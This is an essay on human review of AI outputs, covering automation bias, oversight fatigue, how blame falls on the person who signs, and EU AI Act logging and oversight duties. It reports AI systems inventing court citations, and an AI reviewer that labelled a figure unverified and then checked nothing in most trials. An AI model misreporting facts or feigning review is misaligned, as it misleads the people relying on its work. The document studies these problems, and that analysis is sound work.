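Reviewers with enough time and evidence may still not examine that evidence. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and EU lawmakers name it in the AI Act's article on human oversight. It is most likely when a system works well. Sterz and colleagues point out that turning to other tasks is rational when a system is nearly always right. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit can grow into what psychologists call "learned carelessness". People who see the system's answer first also tend to notice the evidence that fits it, an effect called *anchoring*.

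Too much trust can lead to missed errors even when the reviewer is an AI, which does not get bored. In another part of Lijo's experiment, 30% of the drafts were flawed. When the prompt told the AI reviewer the true error rate, it made look-ups in all 40 reviews and let no errors through. When the prompt said the rate was 3%, it made no look-ups in 29 of 40 reviews, and nine briefs went out with a wrong figure. Skipping the check would have been the right choice at a 3% error rate, given the costs of checking and of errors stated in the prompt, so the misses came from bad information. A warning to treat the stated record as unverified did not help. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the figure unverified and then checked nothing.

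Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the *low-prevalence effect*. One likely reason is that people who almost never find anything learn to stop looking sooner. If the effect carries over to the review of AI output, the detection rate *h* will depend partly on the error rate *e*, and a reviewer may catch a smaller share of errors as the AI system improves. Suppose Keller's bank buys a better system, and the error rate falls from 5% to 0.5% while Keller's detection rate falls from 60% to 40%. Flawed recommendations that get through still drop from 2% to 0.3% of all recommendations. But each flawed loan is now more likely to get past Keller, which matters if the rare errors are the expensive ones. Detection may fall further over a long session of approvals.

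A trial from November 2026 examined what happens when a trusted system starts to fail. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The participants read that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its recommendations so that its accuracy fell over four blocks of ten sounds, from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. In the last block, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording than the audio, as a further sign of malfunction.

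The participants' own accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Since every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, 58% is also their detection rate for that block. Random guessing would have averaged 50%. Afterwards, only six of the 48 reported without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

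Half of the participants had to judge each sound themselves before they saw the recommendation. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, and Sterz and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such methods partly counter anchoring. Schlicker and colleagues expected judging first to help, but it did not. In the last block, those who judged first were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Results varied so much within each group of 24 that this gap may be due to chance, so the trial is not good evidence that judging first does harm.

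The accuracy of this group's first answers did not fall significantly across the four blocks, so the participants could still hear what they needed to hear. Yet as the system got worse, they made more mistakes after seeing its recommendation than before. Their confidence in their own judgement also dropped sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants blamed themselves for the disagreements. If so, reviewers may need a reason to believe that the machine can be wrong, as well as evidence and a requirement to use it. The advertised accuracy of 96% instead encouraged these participants to trust the system.

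The setting was artificial. The participants had no patient to examine and little other clinical information. The system deteriorated quickly and in the same order for everyone. The last block combined wrong recommendations with mismatched pictures, so nobody can separate the two effects. Real malfunctions may be subtler, and Schlicker and colleagues expect that tiredness and time pressure would make them even harder to notice in a clinic.

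### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

A reviewer who meets all the conditions today may not meet them in a year. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI agents erodes the abilities that supervision requires ("oversight degrades the overseer"). They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", in which she argued that operators get less practice as machines take over more of their work, but still have to step in during the rare and difficult situations that call for the most skill.

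They argue that this happens in two ways with AI agents. Agents keep asking for permission to continue, and users who approve repeated requests stop reading them, which is known as "approval fatigue". Over time, people who no longer write code or analyse documents themselves also become worse at judging such work. People who start out with AI tools may never learn to judge it well. Even experts tend to rely on agents too much just outside their field, as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language.

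Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour that kind of output, which would make the next round of reviews even less careful.

Mitchell and colleagues draw on a large literature about automation and on studies of chatbots, but their evidence on agents is largely developers' own reports and observations of how developers work. The study they cite for reduced brain connectivity involved people writing essays with AI. They present the feedback loop as a risk rather than something they have observed. Much of the research also concerns people who use AI to do their work, and these people may lose skills from lack of practice whether or not they review anything. An organisation could test the claim directly by planting comparable errors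 in the work that the same reviewers check over many months and seeing whether the detection rate falls.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. The distinction is fair, but it shows that adapting will be harder, not impossible. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but note that explanations can themselves be wrong and that no interface prevents fatigue after hours of approvals. They also reject the view that better-aligned AI will make human review unnecessary, partly because training such AI depends on ratings from the same tired people.

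Their proposals include regular practice without AI, breaks, rotation between tasks, and planted errors, with rest or retraining for reviewers who miss them. They also want to bar anyone who would benefit from an approval from reviewing it, such as a loan officer on commission. They also suggest having reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's. This did not help in the heart-sound trial, but that trial measured accuracy in a single session. Schlicker and colleagues think that judging first may still help physicians keep their diagnostic skills, though it takes extra time.

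### When review improves the result

Human review sometimes improves results, even in the heart-sound trial. In the last three blocks, participants were more accurate than the AI system alone, most clearly in the final one, where they scored 58% and the system scored zero. But in the first block, the system alone would have been right 90% of the time, and participants lowered this to 81%.

The terms from the approval formula explain the difference. When there are only two possible answers, a reviewer adds a correct decision by catching an error and loses one by rejecting a sound recommendation. Review therefore raises accuracy only if

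`e·h > (1 − e)·f`

In the first block, *e* was 10%. For accuracy to be 81%, the participants must have rejected between about 9% and 21% of the correct recommendations, depending on how many of the wrong ones they caught. There were nine correct recommendations for every wrong one, so even catching every wrong one could not have made up for that. In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so every override was a gain. By the same count, Keller's overrides were a net gain, with 30 caught errors against 19 false alarms. The bank might weigh them differently, since a bad loan of €18,000 probably costs it more than turning away a good customer.

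Schlicker and colleagues note that success can also mean doing no worse than people without AI. By that standard, the participants failed in the last three blocks. With the failing system, they did better than the system itself but worse than people who judged the sounds unaided. A hospital that wants a safety net may be content with the comparison to the system, but one deciding whether to use the system at all also needs the comparison to unaided people.

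Other evidence is more encouraging. Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which human operators identified the errors of automated systems, and five of the six emergency physicians mentioned earlier removed the invented splint from an AI-written draft. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews in which it looked up a line that exposed the error. These reviewers all had something to check the output against, such as the patient's record or the company's accounts.

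Some designs ask people to decide only where the machine is unsure. Sterz and colleagues describe one in which the AI system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 95%. If the set has a single answer, the system uses it without asking a person. Otherwise a person chooses from the set, and for certain tasks this produced more accurate decisions than letting the person choose freely. The restriction keeps people from replacing a good answer with a bad one, but in up to 5% of cases the right answer is not in the set, so the person cannot choose it.

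## How blame comes to rest on the person who signed

When an approved decision turns out to be wrong, people also use the sign-off record to find out whose fault it was. Suppose the borrower whose bonus the AI system misread stops repaying the €18,000 next spring. Keller's manager looks up the case and finds one name, m.keller, beside the word APPROVED. The people who bought the AI system, set the caseload and kept loan officers out of the payslip system do not appear in that line.

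*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) named this position. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who had little control over an automated system but absorbs the blame when it fails. This protects the technology's reputation "at the expense of the nearest human operator". Elish distinguishes this from ordinary scapegoating because the way the system divides up the work steers blame towards the operator, which can happen without anybody intending it. She studied how the public comes to see someone as at fault, mainly through American news coverage, and left theories of legal liability aside.

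### Three Mile Island

Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. At 4 a.m., two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the reactor's cooling system. The automatic controls shut the reactor down and started backup pumps, as designed. But a relief valve opened to release pressure and then jammed open, and cooling water drained out through it. Some of the backup pipes were also useless because workers had left their valves closed after a test two days earlier. No indicator in the control room showed the position of those valves.

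The operators faced many alarms at once but had no gauge that directly showed how much cooling water was left. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and switched off the remaining backup pumps. The reactor then went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the core melted.

The operators controlled the pumps, and their decision made the accident much worse, but other people had controlled what the operators could see and what condition the plant was in. Engineers had designed the control panel. Managers had kept the reactor running even though they knew the filters clogged repeatedly, and they had told workers to test the valves in a way that saved time and money.

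Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error. Much of the early coverage relied on press releases from the plant's management, the governor's office and the nuclear regulator. When the regulator's report came out, the Associated Press wrote that the operators had made the accident far more serious than it needed to be because they did not understand what the reactor was doing. Their lack of understanding at least partly excuses them, but the article presented it as the failing and mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end. A presidential commission later described problems throughout the plant's organisation, but it wrote early in its report that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures".

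### Air France Flight 447

In 2009, Air France Flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measured its airspeed. On an Airbus A330, the pilots' controls send instructions to a computer, which moves the parts of the plane. Normally the computer overrides any instruction that would make the plane stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. Without a reliable airspeed, the autopilot could not work, and the plane switched to a mode that gave the pilots primary control and removed the protection against stalling.

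One of the two junior pilots in the cockpit pulled back on the stick, raising the nose, and a voice warned of a stall. The pilots had learned to lower the nose in a stall, and Elish grants that they should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. But the plane made it hard for them to understand what was happening. One pilot pushed forward while the other pulled back, and neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing. When the angle reached 41 degrees, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning came back, so the correct action set off an alarm. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze, killing all 228 people on board.

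French investigators attributed the crash to several causes, including the frozen tubes, feedback from the plane's systems, and the pilots' training and responses. American news reports focused on the pilots. A CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this plane.

Elish also points to two rules that would put the blame on a pilot in almost any such accident. Under US aviation regulations, the pilot in command is "directly responsible for" the operation of the aircraft and has final authority over it, however much of the flying a computer does. For certification purposes, an autopilot works correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. It meets that standard even if the pilots can no longer understand what the plane is doing when they take over, so any failure can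 only be theirs.

French courts have since taken a different view of Flight 447. In 2023, a lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus, finding some "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). In May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. The aviation magazine Airways reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible" because they should have dealt sooner with known risks, including icing and inadequate pilot training. Both companies said they would appeal, according to Newsday (2026).

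Blame can therefore move from the operator to the organisation, but here it took seventeen years. Elish expects moral crumple zones to form immediately after a highly publicised accident, before investigators have finished. She contrasts her two cases with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in at least six accidents in the 1980s. When technicians typed certain commands quickly, the machine released radiation but displayed an error indicating it had not, so they repeated the dose. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced them to the software, and newspapers blamed the computer.

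The technicians also could have learned of the malfunction only from patients' reports of pain. At Three Mile Island and on Flight 447, the operators had some information and some control, and news readers could easily imagine doing better. Most reviewers of AI output also have some information and some control. Three accidents are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a reviewer who sees half the payslip may attract more blame than one who sees none of it.

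### The test driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. Elish wrote when Vasquez was facing possible charges, and predicted that self-driving cars would probably create moral crumple zones. Much more is now known about who controlled what, mainly from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

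The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and each time it changed the classification it discarded her previous positions. Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians outside a crosswalk. The software did not calculate that a crash was imminent until 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay before hard braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the driver take over. By the end of that second, braking could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe.

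Unlike the Therac-25 technicians, Vasquez could have seen the danger. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of that time looking down. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB examined sight lines, lighting and braking distances and concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

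Uber's choices had made it more likely that a lapse by the driver would kill someone:

| Uber's choice | What it removed |
|---|---|
| Test with one person in the car instead of two, from autumn 2017 | A second pair of eyes on the road |
| Switch off Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, to avoid radar interference | A system that might have prevented the crash or reduced its force, according to Volvo's simulations |
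| Rarely review the video from the camera facing the driver | The chance to notice a driver who kept looking down |

Uber had reason to expect such lapses. In the eleven months to February 2018, its occasional video checks found 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones. It fired nine and retrained the others. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had looked at video of Vasquez before the crash. The investigators also noted that people are very poor at monitoring automation and get worse at it as the automation fails less often. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

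The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. By law, the NTSB does not assign blame, but prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide and declined to charge Uber. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

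The prosecutor told the court that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to watch the road. Her lawyer replied that a crash was bound to happen eventually with only one employee in the car, and said she had been looking at a work messaging program on a second phone, not the television show. Either way, she was not watching the road, and she deserves some of the blame. Elish's concept fits the overall result better than it fits Vasquez's own conduct, because several decisions contributed to Herzberg's death and the prosecutors pursued only the last one, made by the lowest-ranking person involved.

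### What the record adds

A sign-off record can produce the same result without a newspaper or a prosecutor. It contains one name, so a reader looking for who was responsible finds only one candidate. It also contains an exact time, 14:07:31 in Keller's case, which makes the approval look like the moment things went wrong. The bank may have set Keller's caseload over months of budget meetings, but those meetings don't appear in the log for a loan application.

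The record also exists before anything goes wrong, so an organisation can decide in advance whose name it will contain. Elish mentions a 2015 proposal by Tesla under which a car in autonomous mode would change lanes only after the driver had "signed off" by clicking the turn signal. The click could make the driver check the mirror, but it would also leave evidence that the driver had agreed to the manoeuvre, regardless of what the driver could see.

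More detailed records do not necessarily spread the blame more fairly. The camera in the Uber car recorded where Vasquez looked throughout the trip, which is far more than any approval log would record. Uber could have used such video before the crash to find out that its safety arrangement was failing, but investigators used the video from this trip afterwards to establish what one driver had done.

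### Whether a signature justifies blame

Elish describes how blame moves. Whether the person who signed deserves it is a separate question, and the argument that a signature cannot settle it has two premises:

1. A person deserves blame for missing an error only if they had control over the outcome and access to the facts that would have revealed the error.
2. A signature shows neither control nor access.
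3. Therefore, a signature does not show that the signer deserves blame for missing the error.

The first premise resembles the view of Sterz and colleagues, described earlier, that moral responsibility requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control. The conclusion follows from the premises, but other evidence could still show that the signer was at fault, as the video and the sight-line tests did for Vasquez.

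One objection is that people can be to blame for their own ignorance. If Keller could have asked a colleague for the payslip and didn't bother, its absence from the screen is no excuse. The first premise therefore has to cover facts that the signer could reasonably have obtained. The case is harder if Keller knows that nobody can check the income figure and signs anyway. Keller then can't be blamed for failing to spot the error, but can be blamed for vouching for a figure that no one had checked. How much blame Keller deserves for that depends on whether Keller could have refused. A loan officer who would lose the job after the third refusal is less free to refuse than one whose manager responds by fetching the payslip.

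The second premise is weaker when the signature comes with a specific statement. If Keller signs "I have compared the income with the original payslip", the bank has Keller's word that the payslip was available. If the statement is false, Keller has lied. But if every loan officer has to tick the same sentence to close a case, the tick is again poor evidence of what any of them could see.

It is also doubtful whether control and access are enough to justify blame. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a simulated flying task in which undergraduates earning course credit used an automated aid. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges were always accurate. The aid gave six instructions that the gauges contradicted, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average. Only one student followed none. Professionals with more at stake might do better. But if almost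 everyone in a position makes the same mistake, replacing the person who happened to make it will not prevent the next one. Whoever designed the position may then deserve more of the blame, particularly if they could have tested it first.

Both the signer and the organisation can be to blame. The fact that Vasquez was looking at a phone does not reduce Uber's responsibility for removing the second operator. But a sign-off record makes the signer's responsibility much easier to find than anyone else's.

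### Green's case against human-oversight policies

Governments often allow an algorithm to influence important decisions on the condition that a person has the final say. Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other policy documents of this kind in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Washington State, for example, lets public agencies use facial recognition in certain cases if high-impact decisions receive "meaningful human review". Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgment when the algorithm produces a particular output, as when a judge decides whether to follow a risk score.

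Green argues that these policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. Second, as a result, the requirement offers little protection but makes a faulty or controversial algorithm look acceptable, so an agency can adopt the algorithm without addressing its faults. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker or police officer who made the final decision. Green says that policymakers justify the requirement by appealing to rights and dignity but rarely cite evidence that it protects either.

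The first step is an empirical claim that holds better for some tasks than for others. Reviewers with independent evidence do catch errors, such as the emergency physicians who removed an invented splint from a patient's notes. The second step is harder to test, because a survey of policies shows what they require but not whether governments would have rejected the same algorithms if human review had not been available. Green's reasoning applies even when officials act in good faith, since an official who believes that caseworkers will catch the errors has less reason to ask how many there are.

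Green proposes *institutional oversight* as an alternative to banning government algorithms or leaving them to run alone. It has two stages. First, the agency must justify in writing why the algorithm is suitable for the decision at all. If it plans to rely on human reviewers, it must show evidence that such review works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. Second, the agency must publish the justification, and it may use the algorithm only after the public has had a chance to review the justification and a democratic process has approved it.

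This would shift the burden of proof from the person at the end of the process to the agency that designed it, before anyone is harmed. A bank could copy the first stage by testing how many misread payslips its loan officers catch before relying on their review. The second stage is harder to copy because a private company has no electorate. Even in government, the people who approve the justification could sign it as carelessly as any other document, but they would at least be signing a claim about the whole system, which outsiders could check against data.

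### The case for holding signers responsible

A signature can also protect people, because it gives the signer a reason to refuse. If an engineer will have to answer for a change to the payment system, she can insist on seeing how the AI agent tested it before she approves. A reviewer who faces no consequences has a weaker argument for demanding more time or better access. On this view, signing without having checked is a breach of duty, and excusing everyone who lacked the means to check would reward people for never asking for the means. The view is persuasive as long as the signer can actually refuse.

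Responsibility may also make people more careful. According to *Check the box!* (2023), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found in flight simulations that making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions can reduce automation bias. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar benefit in a simulated combat task, where 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

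Other results suggest that telling people they are responsible isn't enough. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied airline pilots in simulated flights and found that holding them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. But that comparison was made after the fact, and careful people may be more likely to feel accountable.

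*Check the box!* reports an experiment closer to office work, in which participants selected job applicants with the help of an AI-based dashboard. The researchers told some participants that the system could make errors, reminded others that they were responsible for the decision, and gave the rest only general information. Participants told about possible errors checked the system's recommendations more thoroughly, while those reminded of their responsibility did not. Those who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants.

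A name field on an approval form is more like that reminder than a conversation in which Keller must defend a decision. This may explain part of the difference between the studies, although the tasks and participants also differed. Keller's bank would probably gain more by telling loan officers that the AI system confuses yearly and monthly bonuses than by adding a second line about responsibility.

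The remaining argument for a named signer is that without one, nobody may answer for the harm. Elish discusses the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's "problem of many hands", in which each of the many people who contribute to a system can point to the others. Nissenbaum's example is the Therac-25, which involved so many programmers and executives that it was hard to say which individuals were responsible. Blaming "the computer" spared the technicians but did not identify anyone either. A named signer at least gives an injured person someone to question. The signer should have to explain what happened, but having to explain is different from being guilty, and the explanation may be that the payslip was in a system they couldn't open.

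### Lawyers and invented citations

Court filings are a clear case in which the signer could have checked. AI systems sometimes invent court decisions or misquote real ones, and a lawyer can usually find out by looking up the case. In April 2026 the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a New York bankruptcy judge for such errors in an emergency motion. The motion had incorrect citations, misquoted judges and garbled sentences, according to Bar and Bench's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises to US court for filing errors*.

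The firm had rules against this. Its lawyers had to complete two training modules before using generative AI, and the firm tracked and verified that they had done so. They also had to check all AI output independently. In this case they did not follow the rules, and the firm's standard review of the finished document also missed the errors. The firm's good records of who had taken the training did not help it find the false citations. Carrier Management (2026) reports that the opposing law firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found them. That firm had a reason to look, and its success shows that the errors could be found. Andrew Dietderich, the partner who wrote the apology, took responsibility. That was appropriate by the standard above, since his firm had the expertise, access to the sources and the power not to file.

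In a federal case in Delaware, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief that cited AI-invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The third, who was acting as local counsel, said he had received the filing at the last minute, though he accepted responsibility for its errors. The judge treated the breach of duty and the penalty as separate questions. That seems fair to someone who had little time to check the brief but could perhaps have refused to let it go out.

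Courts sometimes penalise only the individual. Delaware's Court of Chancery fined a lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger $2,500 for failing to verify a brief that contained AI-generated errors, but chose not to penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*. If the lawyer had the time and the means to look up the citations, the fine went to the right person. Whether the firm also deserved a fine depends on how it organised the checking.

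Penalties have not stopped the problem. Mukunda (2026), in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI’s Hype*, reports that a database of similar incidents grew from around 90 entries to 1,333 in a year, many of them from small firms and people representing themselves. The threat of a fine may still make lawyers more careful. Many more people probably used AI to write court filings in the second year, and the database leaves out filings whose signers found the invented case and deleted it.

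## What EU law requires of human oversight and its records

Courts and investigators usually wait until an error has done harm to ask who could have caught it. EU lawmakers tried to settle part of that question in advance with the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force in August 2024. Many of its rules concern *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that assess job applicants or borrowers and those that keep a medical device safe. The Act requires logs and human oversight for these systems, but it does not expressly require anyone to find out how many errors the overseers catch.

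The Act divides the duties between the provider and the deployer. The *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses it. Keller's bank deploys the system that reads payslips, and the company that sold the bank that system is the provider. If the bank had built the system for itself, it would be both. Using AI to assess whether a person is creditworthy counts as high-risk. Using it to write code for a payment system normally does not, so the engineer who approves AI-written changes would usually fall outside these rules.

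### Logs and how long to keep them

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to build high-risk systems that can record events automatically throughout the systems' lifetime. The logs must help people notice when a system may pose a risk or has changed substantially. They must also help the provider monitor the system after selling it and the deployer monitor it in use.

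All of this concerns how the system behaves. For most high-risk systems, Article 12 does not expressly require the reviewer's name or decision, so the bank's record about Keller contains more than the article expressly requires. Providers will probably log such decisions anyway, because a bank can hardly monitor a system without knowing how often its staff reject the output.

The Act is more specific about *remote biometric identification*, for example comparing faces from a street camera with a watchlist. The log must record at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. It need not record how long those people looked or whether they hesitated. But somebody else can use the recorded image and database to repeat the comparison, which nobody could do from Keller's log line alone. The Act's minimum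 requires input data only for matches, so it would not help anyone find faces that the system failed to recognise.

Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 19*, and Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Six months is short for a loan. If these rules had applied when Keller approved the €18,000 in November, the minimum would have run out in May, perhaps just as the borrower stopped repaying. But the period must also suit the system's purpose, so loan logs presumably have to be kept longer. Banks must keep the logs with the documents that financial services law requires.

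### What the provider must make possible

*Article 14* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. The oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it should match the system's risks, autonomy and context. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

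The overseers must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

| Ability in Article 14(4) | What it could mean for Keller |
|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it, including to detect anomalies | Knowing that it sometimes confuses yearly and monthly bonuses |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Still expecting errors after forty sound recommendations |
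| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Knowing which income figure the recommendation rests on |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Rejecting a recommendation, with effect |
| (e) Intervene or stop the system | Halting it when bonuses keep going wrong |

Sterz and colleagues' conditions, described earlier, fit this list fairly well. Abilities (a) and (c) concern epistemic access, (d) and (e) concern causal power, and (b) concerns attention. But the list does not mention independent evidence, such as the payslip, or the time needed to read it. A lawyer could argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee a system without both. The provider's lawyer could reply that an on-screen summary is appropriate and proportionate for a loan of this size.

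The list includes detecting anomalies, but only as something overseers must be able to do. If Keller has everything necessary and still misses a misread bonus, that miss alone does not put the provider in breach of Article 14. The article also does not require the provider to count such misses.

Oversight must also address risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. Approving a long queue of outputs unread is foreseeable. If the system's intended purpose is to support a real review, a provider arguably has to design against unread approvals, for instance by leaving out a button that approves fifty cases at once. This reading seems plausible, but no court has yet tested it.

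### What the deployer must add

Keller's ability to catch an error depends on many things the provider does not control. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them "the necessary support". The Act does not define that support. It is the vaguest requirement and perhaps the most useful, because it could include time, access to the payslip or a colleague to ask.

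Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use. If the instructions require reviewers to compare the income with the original payslip, a bank that keeps its loan officers out of the payslip system is in breach. Strict instructions protect providers from blame when something goes wrong, but a system that needs fifteen minutes of human checking per case is harder to sell. Article 26 lets deployers organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, so the bank sets Keller's caseload, but it must still provide the necessary support.

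Article 26(5) comes closest to requiring deployers to detect errors. They must monitor how the system operates. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay and stop using it. They must report serious incidents immediately. But this duty concerns faults in the system, so a bank could monitor its AI system closely and never learn that its loan officers miss 40% of the misread bonuses. A bank can also fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules of financial services law.

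### Two people for one match

Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a remote biometric identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The word "separately" suggests that each should judge the match independently instead of reviewing the other's decision, though two officers could discuss the match first and still fill in separate forms. The second person adds less if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

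EU or national law can exempt systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum from this requirement if it considers the requirement disproportionate. These are among the most likely uses of the technology. When police use such a system on recorded material, Article 26(10) also prohibits them from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. They must document each use in the police file and send annual reports to the authorities. The article does not expressly require those reports to include the number of false matches that officers caught.

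Sorted by whether they concern the occurrence of a review, the opportunity to catch an error or actual detection, the duties look like this:

| Duty | Who owes it | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Make the system able to log events (Art. 12) | Provider | Occurrence |
| Keep the logs (Art. 19) | Provider | Occurrence |
| Keep the logs (Art. 26(6)) | Deployer | Occurrence |
| Enable effective oversight and the five abilities (Art. 14(1)–(4)) | Provider | Opportunity |
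| Assign competent, trained people with authority and support (Art. 26(2)) | Deployer | Opportunity |
| Have two people verify a biometric match (Art. 14(5)) | Provider builds in or specifies the measure; deployer carries out its part | Occurrence and opportunity |
| Monitor the system and report risks (Art. 26(5)) | Deployer | Detection of faults in the system, without a detection rate for reviewers |

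### What the 2026 amendment changed

None of these duties applies yet. Those for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit assessment, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 entered into force and moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI systems built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. In the recitals of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers say they delayed the duties because the technical standards and the national authorities that will supervise the rules were late.

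The amendment does not alter the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 or 26. It does alter which systems they reach.

The European Union moved machinery to a list of products to which most of the AI Act does not apply directly. This affects, for example, an AI system that stops a robot arm when a worker comes too close. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the EU's machinery law by August 2028. These must reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act, which include logging and oversight, and a few others, including Article 19. The change does not require the Commission to carry over the duty in Article 26 for deployers to assign competent and supported overseers, although workplace safety law may require something similar.

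For other products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 where existing product law already protects people at least as well. In those cases it may limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include Articles 12, 14 and 19, but it may not lower the overall level of protection. The deployer's duties in Article 26 are again outside this range, so they still apply here.

The cutoff for exempting older systems moves with the deadline. If a provider puts a system on the market before the new date, the high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change to its design. According to the recitals, one unit sold in time is enough to cover later units of the same type and model. Keller's bank could therefore buy an unchanged payslip system in 2029 and have none of the duties in the table. Because many AI systems change often, the exemption's effect will depend heavily on which updates count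 as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The amendment also softened the more general duty in Article 4, which used to require providers and deployers of all AI systems to take measures to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now have to take measures to support the development of this "AI literacy", but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers were responding to complaints that the stricter duty burdened small firms. Deployers still have a stricter duty for the people who oversee high-risk systems. The bank could meet the new literacy duty with a course that Keller failed to follow, but it would still breach Article 26(2) if Keller lacked the necessary competence.

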